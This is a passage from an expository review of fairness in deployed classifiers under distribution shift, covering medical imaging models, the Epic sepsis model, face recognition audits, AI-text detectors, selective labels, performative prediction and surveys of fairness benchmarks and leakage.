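This does not directly refute Yang and colleagues, because Gupta and colleagues used a single data set, with no shift between hospitals, and measured gaps in AUC. A classifier can rank sick patients above healthy ones equally well in two groups but give everyone in one group lower scores. The AUC is then the same in both groups, but using the same threshold for both misses more sick patients in the group with lower scores.

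*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that removing demographic information can create new bias. If a network's features contain no information about sex, a classifier that uses only those features must satisfy demographic parity, which conflicts with equalized odds when prevalence differs between the sexes.

The paper's experiment used X-rays of patients with and without fluid in the lungs. After half of the images of women with the disease were removed, its prevalence in the test data was about 21% among women and 31% among men. Suppose a classifier marks 30% of each sex positive and finds 70% of the sick patients in both. Its FPR would be about 20% for women and 12% for men. The experiment does not test Yang and colleagues' finding about new hospitals, because its training and test data had the same shift, but it shows why a developer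 should measure error rates directly instead of assuming that a network with less demographic information is fair.

### Medical foundation models

Training on more images, or without diagnostic labels, has not removed fairness gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, which learned from X-rays paired with doctors' written reports. On 666 Californian images, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists or better, but the rate at which it missed disease varied more between demographic groups than theirs did. The comparison may understate the radiologists' gaps, because the researchers averaged their results. If one radiologist misses disease more often in women and another misses it more often in men, those gaps can cancel out in the average.

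The same study tested CheXzero on 48 findings in Spanish X-rays. The gap in miss rates between men and women exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 findings, and the gap between the youngest and oldest adults exceeded 20 points for 45. The most extreme figures are unreliable. For example, the 100-point gap for breathing tubes in the neck comes from only 163 images, divided among several age groups.

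Another study, *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), used three data sets to test six models trained on images and text. It also found gaps between age groups, but more equal results by sex and race. All six models did worse at detecting collapsed lungs when the image showed no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. A model that relies on the drain works best for patients who have already been diagnosed.

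The patients in the original training data can also determine whom an adapted model serves best. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* compares two models trained on different collections of eye photographs. In one collection, 28% of the people were under 40 and 4% were over 70. In the other, the shares were 2% and 52%. The models detected diabetic eye disease about equally well overall, but the one trained on younger people had an AUC 0.073 higher for patients under 40 and 0.047 lower for those over 70. The collections may differ in more than age, so age may not explain the whole difference. A hospital that adapts such a model would not see this imbalance in the overall AUC and may know little about the ages of the people in the original data.

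### What public data sets leave out

Public data sets let researchers repeat one another's tests, but testing a classifier on a second data set is only a substitute for testing it where people use it. Nobody grants loans or jobs based on the census income predictions, and Ding and colleagues intend their data for comparing methods, not for studying inequality. The X-ray collections include only people who had an X-ray, so if one group has less access to hospitals, its sick members who never arrive are not counted as missed cases.

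Missing information also limits which gaps researchers can measure. Only two of the six X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used record race, so researchers can't use the other four to check whether a classifier treats racial groups equally. The diagnoses may also contain errors. Gupta and colleagues, for example, used labels that a program had extracted from radiologists' reports, and counted uncertain cases as negative. If radiologists overlook a disease more often in one group, a classifier that makes the same mistakes will look accurate for that group.

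Even with perfect labels, an archive of images and diagnoses does not record what doctors do with a classifier's predictions. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of sick men and 20% of sick women, and so satisfies equal opportunity. If doctors then catch half of the missed men but only a quarter of the missed women, the hospital as a whole misses 10% of sick men and 15% of sick women.

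## What is seen when classifiers are in use

When a hospital or a police force uses a classifier, doctors examine the patients it flags, and officers question the people it matches to a photograph. Studies of classifiers in use can reveal failures that a test on archived data would miss, but they depend on records that are changed by what doctors and officers do in response to the predictions.

### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

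Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test covering 38,455 stays at their own hospital, where the AUC was only 0.63. The results below are for an alert at any score of 6 or more.

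| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The TPR was 33% and the PPV 12%, so the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about seven out of eight alerts were false.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Epic added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more patients, and the AUC would have stayed the same. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or about 38 for each of the 183 patients.

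Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but answered a different question. The drop in AUC therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a change in how sepsis was labeled.

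The timing of the predictions matters even more. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital and took each patient's highest score up to each of three points in time.

| Scores included | AUC | TPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
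| Only those before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these came before the patient met the formal criteria. A model that uses such orders as inputs can raise a patient's score because a doctor has just prescribed antibiotics, but that doctor doesn't need the warning. This is a form of leakage, since the model's measured performance improves through information that comes too late to be useful. The model also had less data on each patient before treatment began, which may explain some of the decline.

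The Epic sepsis model's accuracy varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

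### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The old version had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one did better at every site.

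| New version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold at which TPR is 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

A hospital cannot safely copy another hospital's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have found fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

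The AUC is also hard to compare between hospitals, because it depends on the mix of patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy of the new version on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts. In about two thirds of these, an emergency department treated the patient and sent them home. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Ranking a very sick patient above someone with a sprained ankle is easy, so a hospital that sees many minor injuries will tend to have a higher AUC.

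Dutta and colleagues also compared three official definitions of sepsis. For the same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition.

Even with one definition, the result depends on what counts as a single prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, using the new version without local training. The AUC was 0.86 with one score per patient, but averaged 0.62 when they checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The hourly evaluation found 24 false alerts for every true one.

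When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm can mute the warning that would have come just before the patient developed sepsis. Their hourly method may be unusually strict, because it compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay. Dutta and colleagues also used an eight-hour window but pooled all the hours, and found an AUC of 0.84. Their model was also trained locally, so the difference between the two AUCs may not be due to the method alone.

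Wong and colleagues checked fairness by comparing AUCs and found that differences between groups mostly followed the groups' rates of sepsis. But an AUC does not show how many false alarms each group gets at the threshold in use. Tuttle and colleagues published results by group at a threshold of 25, which can be used to calculate the false positive rate.

| Group | Prevalence | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
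| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 1% | 23% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 32% | 14% |
| Black patients | 1.9% | 60% | 6% | 16% |
| White patients | 3.9% | 63% | 15% | 14% |

Black and White patients have nearly the same PPV and TPR, but White patients without sepsis are about two and a half times as likely as Black patients without sepsis to get a false alarm. This is the conflict in Chouldechova's equation, and it results largely from the difference in prevalence. The gap between age groups is much larger. The model misses about two thirds of the youngest patients with sepsis, although this figure comes from only 54 cases and has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

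The new version's better results do not help patients in hospitals that have kept the original. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

### Face analysis and face recognition

Outside auditors can also test a commercial product without access to its users' records. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden to test three companies' software for classifying a face as male or female. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but was never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

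Existing benchmarks would have hidden most of this difference. In IJB-A, which the US government designed to be geographically diverse, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, compared with 21.3% in the new collection. If a classifier is wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women, those errors lower its overall accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on IJB-A and 7.4 on the new collection.

Skin type in the collection was closely tied to the country where a photograph was taken, since 86% of the African members had darker skin and 97% of the European ones had lighter skin. The South African photographs help separate the two, because about a fifth of the members in them were lighter-skinned. Errors were highest for darker-skinned women there too. The portraits had steady lighting and frontal poses, so the audit does not show how the products would perform on poorer photographs.

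After the three companies released new versions, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and found much lower error rates for darker-skinned women. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still had high error rates for this group. An audit may therefore lead companies to improve the products it names, but those improvements do not show that the rest of the market has improved.

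Face recognition is a different task, in which software searches a gallery of photographs for the person in a new photograph. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests such software. In slides with data up to 2026, NIST reports broad and lasting gains in accuracy and lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

Large differences between groups remain in some products. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes tests with about 350,000 people in the gallery. A false alarm occurs when the software matches someone outside the gallery to someone in it. In one highlighted example, the false alarm rate is about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women. In another, it is 19 times as high for West African women as for East European women. In a third, it stays within a factor of three for every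 group.

These ratios depend partly on how many people from each group are in the gallery. If false matches occur mostly within a person's own group, and each comparison has a small chance f of producing one, then a search against N people from that group gives a false alarm with probability of about N × f. The gallery contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. With equal numbers, the 200-fold difference would shrink to about 60-fold, while the 19-fold difference would grow to about 50-fold. Some algorithms do not follow this formula, so the adjusted figures are rough, but they show why, as NIST warns, a ratio from one gallery does not apply to another.

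In face recognition, missed matches and false matches also have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, missed matches depend strongly on image quality, so a camera that underexposes dark skin can create a gap between groups. False match rates differ between groups even in good photographs, possibly because the training data contained too few people from some groups. Better cameras would therefore reduce the gap in missed matches more than the gap in false matches.

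The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that involved a false match. Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Human review does not help if reviewers trust the match more than the other evidence.

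The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and staff confronted customers or banned them from stores because of false matches. Federal regulators barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. They noted that false positive rates were higher in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

### Detectors of AI-written text

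Schools use detectors to find essays that students wrote with a language model. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors falsely flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

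The consequences depend on how many students use AI to cheat. If 10% of each group did so and the detector caught all of them, its PPV would be 68% for native speakers but only 15% for non-native speakers. A teacher who treated every flag as proof would accuse more than five innocent non-native speakers for every guilty one.

Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected each word is to a language model. Text with common words and simple grammar has low perplexity, whether a model or a person still learning English wrote it. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays richer vocabulary, the share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. Asking it to simplify the American essays raised the share flagged from 5% to 57%.

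The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChatGPT had by then rewritten the American essays, so flagging them was no longer clearly a mistake. But ChatGPT had also edited the TOEFL essays, and detectors flagged those less often than before. Unlike AI editing, vocabulary can explain both changes.

The study is also limited because its two sets of writers differed in age and task as well as native language, and because most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already an old model. OpenAI withdrew its detector, one of the seven in the study, in July 2023 because of low accuracy.

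In a later study, Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) dispute that such bias is inevitable. They built their own detectors using essays from the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, and found almost perfect accuracy and no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. The two results are compatible because the studies tested different situations. Jiang and colleagues trained and tested on essays from the same exam, so the source and target distributions matched, while Liang and colleagues tested existing detectors on writers for whom they may not have been designed. A school that buys a general detector is closer to the situation Liang and colleagues tested.

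### When the outcome is known only for some people

Researchers knew who had written each of the essays. In many uses, however, the decision determines whether anyone learns the true label, which is called the selective labels problem. For example, a bank sees whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan.

In a hypothetical example, a bank has 500 applicants from each of two groups, and a positive prediction means that the bank expects repayment and grants the loan.

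| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 300 | 100 |
| Approved and repaid | 270 | 90 |
| Approved and defaulted | 30 | 10 |
| Rejected, outcome unknown | 200 | 400 |

The bank can calculate that the PPV is 90% in both groups, so predictive parity holds. It can also see that the approval rates are 60% and 20%. But the TPR also depends on how many of the people it turned away would have repaid. If R of the rejected applicants would have repaid, then

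TPR in group A = 270 / (270 + R)

The true positive rate (TPR) in group A could be anywhere from 57%, if all 200 rejected applicants would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have. In group B, the range is from 18% to 100%. If 20 of the rejected applicants in group A and 100 in group B would have repaid, the TPRs are 93% and 47%, a large violation of equal opportunity that the bank could not detect from its records. Lending to a random sample of the rejected applicants would narrow these ranges, though some would default. Collecting more applications of the same kind would not help.

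Hospital records can also omit the cases that a classifier misses. Wong and colleagues used a definition of sepsis that requires an order for a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If the model and the doctors both miss a patient's sepsis, the patient is counted as not having sepsis, and the model's error is counted as a true negative.

### When predictions change what they predict

Even when everyone's outcome is eventually known, a prediction may have altered it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose use changes the population. If θ stands for the model's settings, the population that results from using it is D(θ), so each model has its own target distribution. The error that matters is

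average loss of model θ on cases drawn from D(θ)

A developer who trains on old data minimizes loss on the population that an earlier model produced. Developers usually respond by retraining on new data, but the new model changes the population again.

In a hypothetical ward, 30% of patients would develop sepsis without extra care. Doctors pay more attention to patients with higher predicted risks, which lowers the actual rate by 5 points for every 10 points of predicted risk. A model trained on old records predicts 30%, and the rate falls to 15%. The model now seems to predict twice the true risk. After retraining, it predicts 15%, doctors pay less attention, and the rate rises to 22.5%. Further retraining brings the prediction closer to 20%. A prediction of 20% leads to an actual rate of 20%, so retraining at that point changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively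 stable.

They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the population does not react too strongly. The condition is

ε < γ / β

where ε measures how far the distribution moves when the model changes, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how smoothly its slope changes. For squared error in the example, γ and β are equal, so the reaction must be less than one point per point of prediction. It is half a point, and the predictions settle. With a stronger reaction, each correction could overshoot by more than the last.

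A stable model is not necessarily the most useful one. A predicted sepsis risk of 20% is accurate if 20% of patients develop sepsis, but a prediction of 30% is more useful if it prompts extra care and only 15% develop it. The same effect can distort a comparison between groups. If extra care prevents sepsis in men but not in women, the model will seem to overestimate the risk for men, and lowering its predictions for them would take away the care that was protecting them.

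Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues warn that an alert may lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, so some alerts could help cause patients to meet that definition. They consider a large effect unlikely, because the rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived and the old version had already been sending alerts. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the model's scores from doctors during testing, as did Tuttle and colleagues.

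### When a fairness constraint harms the group it should help

A decision can also change the people it concerns. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study loans that raise a borrower's credit score when repaid and lower it after a default. Giving more loans to a disadvantaged group may reduce its average score if many of the additional borrowers default.

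Suppose repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150. For someone who repays with probability q, the expected change is

75q − 150(1 − q)

which is positive only if q is above two thirds. The bank earns 1 unit from each repaid loan and loses 4 from each default, so it makes money only if q is above 80%. A large group has 900 applicants, 70% of whom repay with a probability of 90% and the rest with a probability of 30%. A small group has 100 applicants.

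| Applicants in the small group | Chance of repayment | Expected change in score | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 30 | 70% | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 50 | 30% | −82.5 | −2.5 |

Without a constraint, the bank lends to everyone with a 90% chance of repayment, which is 70% of the large group and 20% of the small one. Under demographic parity, the large group is so profitable that the bank does best by still lending to 70% of it, so it must also lend to 70% of the small group. Under equal opportunity, the most profitable way to equalize the true positive rates is to lend to half of the small group and reduce lending to the large group to 58%.

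| Rule | Share of small group with a loan | Average change in that group's score |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20% | +10.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 50% | +12.8 |
| Demographic parity | 70% | −3.8 |

Demographic parity leaves the small group worse off than no constraint, because 20 of its members receive loans that they will probably fail to repay. Equal opportunity helps the group with these numbers, but might not with others. Liu and colleagues prove that common fairness criteria do not in general promote improvement over time and can cause harm where an unconstrained lender would not. They also find that the criteria help under a wider range of conditions if the bank's scores contain a natural kind of measurement error.

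The model covers a single round of lending and measures well-being only by credit score. A borrower who defaults may still have used the loan to pay for an operation or keep a business open for a year. The result therefore does not show that demographic parity harms borrowers in practice, but equal approval rates are not evidence that the policy helps them.

### Which failures come to light

The known cases are not a random sample of classifiers in use. Researchers investigated the sepsis model because it was widespread and their own hospital had the records, and regulators investigated Rite Aid after its system had produced thousands of false matches. Nine documented wrongful arrests are not enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody has counted all the searches or the people whom police wrongly suspected but did not arrest. Classifiers attract less attention when they work well or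 when the people they harm never learn why a bank or an employer rejected them.

Routine checks might correct this imbalance, but they are often missing. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* (Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of frameworks for buying and monitoring AI tools. Of these frameworks, 84% covered planning, 24% covered continuous improvement, and none covered when to take a tool out of use.

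When a failure is discovered, it usually has several causes that are hard to separate. Epic's own test of the first sepsis model and the test in Michigan used different patients and different definitions of sepsis. The second version used a new type of model, a new label and local training, so its higher AUC does not show which of these changes helped. Wong and colleagues could not measure the effect of local training because all their hospitals had used it. Running both versions silently side by side would have been ideal, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

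## What reviews of the literature show about testing practice

The failures in hospitals, shops and police work came to light after people had begun to rely on the classifiers. Some surveys of the research literature count the data sets, fairness measures and splits that researchers chose for testing fairness methods before that point. A few old data sets dominate the counts.

### General surveys of bias and fairness

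*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) lists 23 sources of bias in data, algorithms and user behaviour. None is called distribution shift, but several describe it.

| Entry | Example from the survey | What differs between source and target |
|---|---|---|
| Population bias | Women are more likely to use Pinterest, and men Reddit | The sizes of the groups, if a developer trains on one site and uses the classifier on the other |
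| Sampling bias | A second nutrition study recruits more people from one fitness group | The sizes of the groups |
| Temporal bias | Twitter users mark a topic with a hashtag at first and later stop | The features of posts on the same topic |
| Omitted variable bias | A new competitor offers a service at half the price, and customers leave without warning from the model | The relation between features and label |

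The nutrition example shows how much the mix of groups can affect an overall trend. Within each of three fitness groups, people who eat more pasta have a lower body mass index. When the groups are the same size, people who eat more pasta have a higher body mass index across the whole sample. When one group makes up more of the sample, that overall trend almost disappears, although nothing has changed within any group. The competitor example is a concept shift because customers with the same records are now more likely to leave.

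Other entries describe problems that a test in a new place would not reveal. COMPAS, for example, uses earlier arrests as a sign of how dangerous a person is, although police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely. If arrests misrepresent crime in the same way in the source and the target, a classifier can predict arrests equally well in both and still be wrong about crime.

Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that researchers have not agreed on a definition of fairness, and they call finding one an open problem. They also note that many papers on fairness constraints use the same data sets.

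*Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and Haas, 2020) is a survey for newcomers that sorts methods by whether they change the training data, the training procedure or the predictions. It ends with four dilemmas: improving fairness can reduce accuracy, fairness criteria conflict, mathematical definitions leave out the social context, and the methods demand more expertise than most users have. Discussing the third, Caton and Haas criticize researchers for relying on "convenience datasets", often from the UCI repository, a public archive that includes Adult. These datasets make methods easy to compare but have little connection with the organizations that would use the methods. Caton and Haas also warn that the data a model is used on may differ from its training data. They see no easy remedy, since companies cannot simply hand over records about their customers.

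### What researchers test on

In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured how common this reliance is. They searched six online databases in 2021 and 2022, followed up references, and asked the papers' authors to check how the survey described their work. They ended up with 341 papers on reducing bias in classifiers for tabular data, 324 of which report experiments.

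| Data set | Papers that used it | Share of the 324 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 249 | 77% |
| COMPAS | 166 | 51% |
| German credit records | 97 | 30% |
| American Community Survey data | 3 | 1% |
| MIMIC-III intensive care records | 3 | 1% |

The papers used 81 real data sets, but 48 of these appear in only one paper each. Adult, COMPAS and the German credit records account for about 62% of all uses. The figure for the American Community Survey data is low partly because Ding and colleagues had released them only the year before the last search. The count excludes methods that work only on images or text, so it does not cover medical imaging.

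A typical paper tests few combinations of data sets, classifiers and fairness measures. Nine in ten used at most four data sets, 70% tested their method on only one type of classifier, and 45% reported only one fairness measure. Researchers used 109 measures in total, and the most common was the demographic parity gap, which appeared in 136 papers. A reader cannot tell from this gap alone how it would respond to a change in prevalence, because that depends on each group's true positive rate and false positive rate.

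Hort and colleagues also recorded how researchers split their data. Of the 324 papers, 232 describe the split and 143 give the number of repetitions. Cross-validation is used in 47 papers, an 80/20 split between training and test data in 39, and a 70/30 split in 35. These figures don't show how researchers assigned rows to each part, so the share of random splits is unknown from them. The popular data sets limit the alternatives to random splits. Adult, for example, comes from a survey of a single year, so researchers can't use it alone to test a classifier on later years.

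Few of the papers treat this as a problem. Hort and colleagues looked at what researchers proposed for future work and found that 40 papers mentioned more measures, 12 more types of classifier and only eight more data sets.

Many data sets are available. Hort and colleagues cite several reviews of them, including one by Le Quy and colleagues that describes 15 data sets in detail and an online catalogue by Fabris and colleagues that covers fields from health to linguistics. Kuhlman and colleagues collected 22 data sets from papers at two conferences and found that most experiments considered only race and gender.

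Even for race, the way researchers usually prepare the data can hide a shift. They often reduce the six demographic categories in COMPAS to "Caucasian" and "not Caucasian". If error rates differ among the groups merged into "not Caucasian", a change in the mix of those groups can create a fairness gap, just as a growing share of elderly women can lower the TPR for women overall.

Hort and colleagues recommend testing a new method on at least three data sets, with at least two fairness measures and preferably ten repetitions. This would improve on much current practice, but a method could meet the standard without being tested under distribution shift. Ten random splits of the Adult data set sample the same population, and adding two more data sets adds two source distributions without testing a shift from any of them. Hort and colleagues also advise researchers to include at least Adult and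 COMPAS so that others can compare results, though they acknowledge the criticism of both. This advice is reasonable for ranking methods, but it also helps keep the old data sets in use.

### Two surveys of fairness under shift

Two surveys cover the work of researchers who study shift directly. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua et al., 2022) classifies methods by what the developer knows about the target. Adaptive methods use target data, partial knowledge of the target distribution, or a causal diagram of what will change. Robust methods use none of these and are designed for a range of possible targets. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (Shao et al., 2024) classifies methods by the kind of shift and then by technique, such as reweighting examples or training for the worst case.

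The two schemes can classify the same method differently. Both surveys include a method by Schumann and colleagues for cases such as when the source data record people's gender and the target data record their race. Barrainkua and colleagues place it among methods for a target with different sensitive information. Shao and colleagues place it under "demographic shift", so a developer who looks up that term would find it alongside Shifty, which assumes that only the proportions of known groups change.

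The surveys agree that most fairness methods assume identical source and target distributions and may fail when these differ. Barrainkua and colleagues add that correcting for unfairness and shift separately can give worse results than correcting for them together.

In their survey, Barrainkua and colleagues divided the methods that use target data by three yes-or-no questions: whether the sensitive attribute is the same as in the source, whether the target cases have labels, and whether they include group membership. They found no method for three of the eight resulting situations.

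| Target data | Same sensitive attribute as source | Different sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and groups | Methods exist | Methods exist |
| Labels only | None found | None found |
| Groups only | Methods exist | Methods exist |
| Neither | Methods exist | None found |

In all three, the developer does not know which group each target case belongs to, which is common in practice. A hospital may have thousands of diagnosed X-rays but no record of the patients' race, as in four of the six collections that Yang and colleagues used.

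Of the 26 methods in the overview table by Shao and colleagues, 11 address covariate shift alone, seven address a combination of shifts, and only one addresses label shift alone. Two address concept shift and two address demographic shift. The other three address "dependence shift", a change in the correlation between group and label, which overlaps with prevalence shift within groups. The seven methods for combined shifts come closest to the conditions in the hospital studies, which found several changes at once.

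### Artificial shifts in familiar data

Barrainkua and colleagues report that many researchers test methods for handling distribution shift by creating artificial shifts in popular fairness data sets, even though data with natural shifts exist. They recommend the American Community Survey data, WILDS and MIMIC-III.

Two years later, Shao and colleagues published a list of common data sets that supports the complaint. Its 14 entries include Adult, COMPAS and the German credit records, but not the American Community Survey data or MIMIC-III. Adult appears with four kinds of shift, depending on which paper used it.

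Four of the six image collections on the list contain no people. Three consist of handwritten digits that researchers coloured, and the fourth of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In one of the digit collections, each colour appears mostly on certain digits in the source data, and the researchers reverse this pattern in the target data. Colour serves as the sensitive attribute. Researchers can use such a collection to test whether a classifier has learned to ignore a misleading cue, but not to estimate how large a fairness gap to expect among patients or borrowers, because they decide how strong the cue is and how far it reverses. Other entries on the list have more natural shifts, including police stops from different years and users of a Slovak social network from different provinces.

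Barrainkua and colleagues suggest a new way to evaluate fair classifiers, which is to test them against the worst distribution within some range of the source. They consider it unrealistic to expect several independent data sets for every problem, and impossible to test every target. Their approach would allow comparisons without new data, but somebody must still choose the range, as with the theoretical bounds on fairness gaps. They also want tests that use a small target sample to detect whether a shift is harmful, since many shifts are not. Shao and colleagues propose future work on new kinds of problem, such as fairness in detecting unfamiliar cases, rather than on how to test existing methods.

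### Which conclusions depend on the old data sets

Much of what the surveys contain would hold even if every experiment had used the Adult dataset. The conflict between fairness criteria, the second dilemma of Caton and Haas, follows from arithmetic. A classification of methods describes how they work, regardless of the data their inventors used. The counts by Hort and colleagues describe research practice and do not rank the methods.

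Claims about how well methods work are more vulnerable, especially the claim in the first dilemma that fairness tends to reduce accuracy. A random split measures that loss only on the source distribution, and in the COMPAS experiment by Maity and colleagues, the loss became a gain on the target. On Adult, the loss also depends on the unusual income threshold. Averaging the figures from many papers on Adult would make a survey more precise about that data set but no more informative about others.

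Repeated use of one dataset also makes the evidence look broader than it is. If 100 papers report that their methods reduce unfairness on Adult, all 100 results depend on the same people, the same year and the same definition of a high income. As with the recordings of brain activity, there are far fewer independent cases than results.

### An audit of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan examined whether the scores in scientific papers are correct, which the fairness surveys do not check. They collected reviews in which researchers had found errors in how their own fields, from medicine to computer security, used machine learning. Leakage occurred in every one of these fields. Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage more broadly than most researchers do, to include testing on the wrong population.

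| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Training and test data are not cleanly separate | The same record appears in both |
| The features include something that would not be available in use | A model predicts high blood pressure from whether the patient takes drugs for it |
| The test data do not come from the population that the claim is about | A test of an autism classifier leaves out borderline cases |

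The autism example involves no leaked information in the narrower sense, but it has a similar effect on the score because borderline cases are often the hardest to diagnose.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a 2022 preprint by Kapoor and Narayanan, counted 329 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. The published version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), counts 294, also in 17 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan keep a running list on their website under the preprint's title, and it had reached 648 papers in 30 fields at its last update in May 2024. The list draws on 41 reviews and the preprint on 20, so the growth does not mean that errors became more common.

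The total also does not show what share of papers have errors. In the preprint, the 11 reviews that state how many papers they examined found problems in 297 of 487, or 61%. The share in other fields could be lower, because researchers are more likely to review a field carefully if they already suspect a problem. Most reviewers read only the papers and did not check the code or data, so the true number of affected papers is probably higher than the total. Kapoor and Narayanan describe their count as a lower bound.

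Kapoor and Narayanan's own study of civil war prediction shows how much such reviewers can miss. Four papers in leading journals reported that more complex models, such as random forests, predicted where civil wars would break out much better than logistic regression, which political scientists have long used. Kapoor and Narayanan reran the analyses and found leakage in all four. After they corrected it, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

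| Paper | Error |
|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) | Filled in missing values in the training and test data together |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) | Reused a data set with values filled in this way |
| Wang (2019) | Reused a data set with values filled in this way |
| Kaufman and colleagues (2019) | Used features that stood in for the outcome |

Filling in missing values can do more damage than the rescaling that Roth found almost harmless. Suppose a program estimates a country's missing income figure from similar countries. If it counts the outbreak of war as one of the similarities, the estimate contains information about the outcome that the model is supposed to predict. The more values are missing, the more of this information the model receives.

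According to Kapoor and Narayanan, nobody could have found any of the four errors by reading the papers. For the two papers that reused a data set, even the code might not have revealed the error, because the faulty step came before their own analysis. An auditor has to trace the data to their origin, which requires other researchers to share both data and code. Hort and colleagues found public code for only 56% of the fairness papers in their survey.

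## Designing a test that supports a claim about deployment

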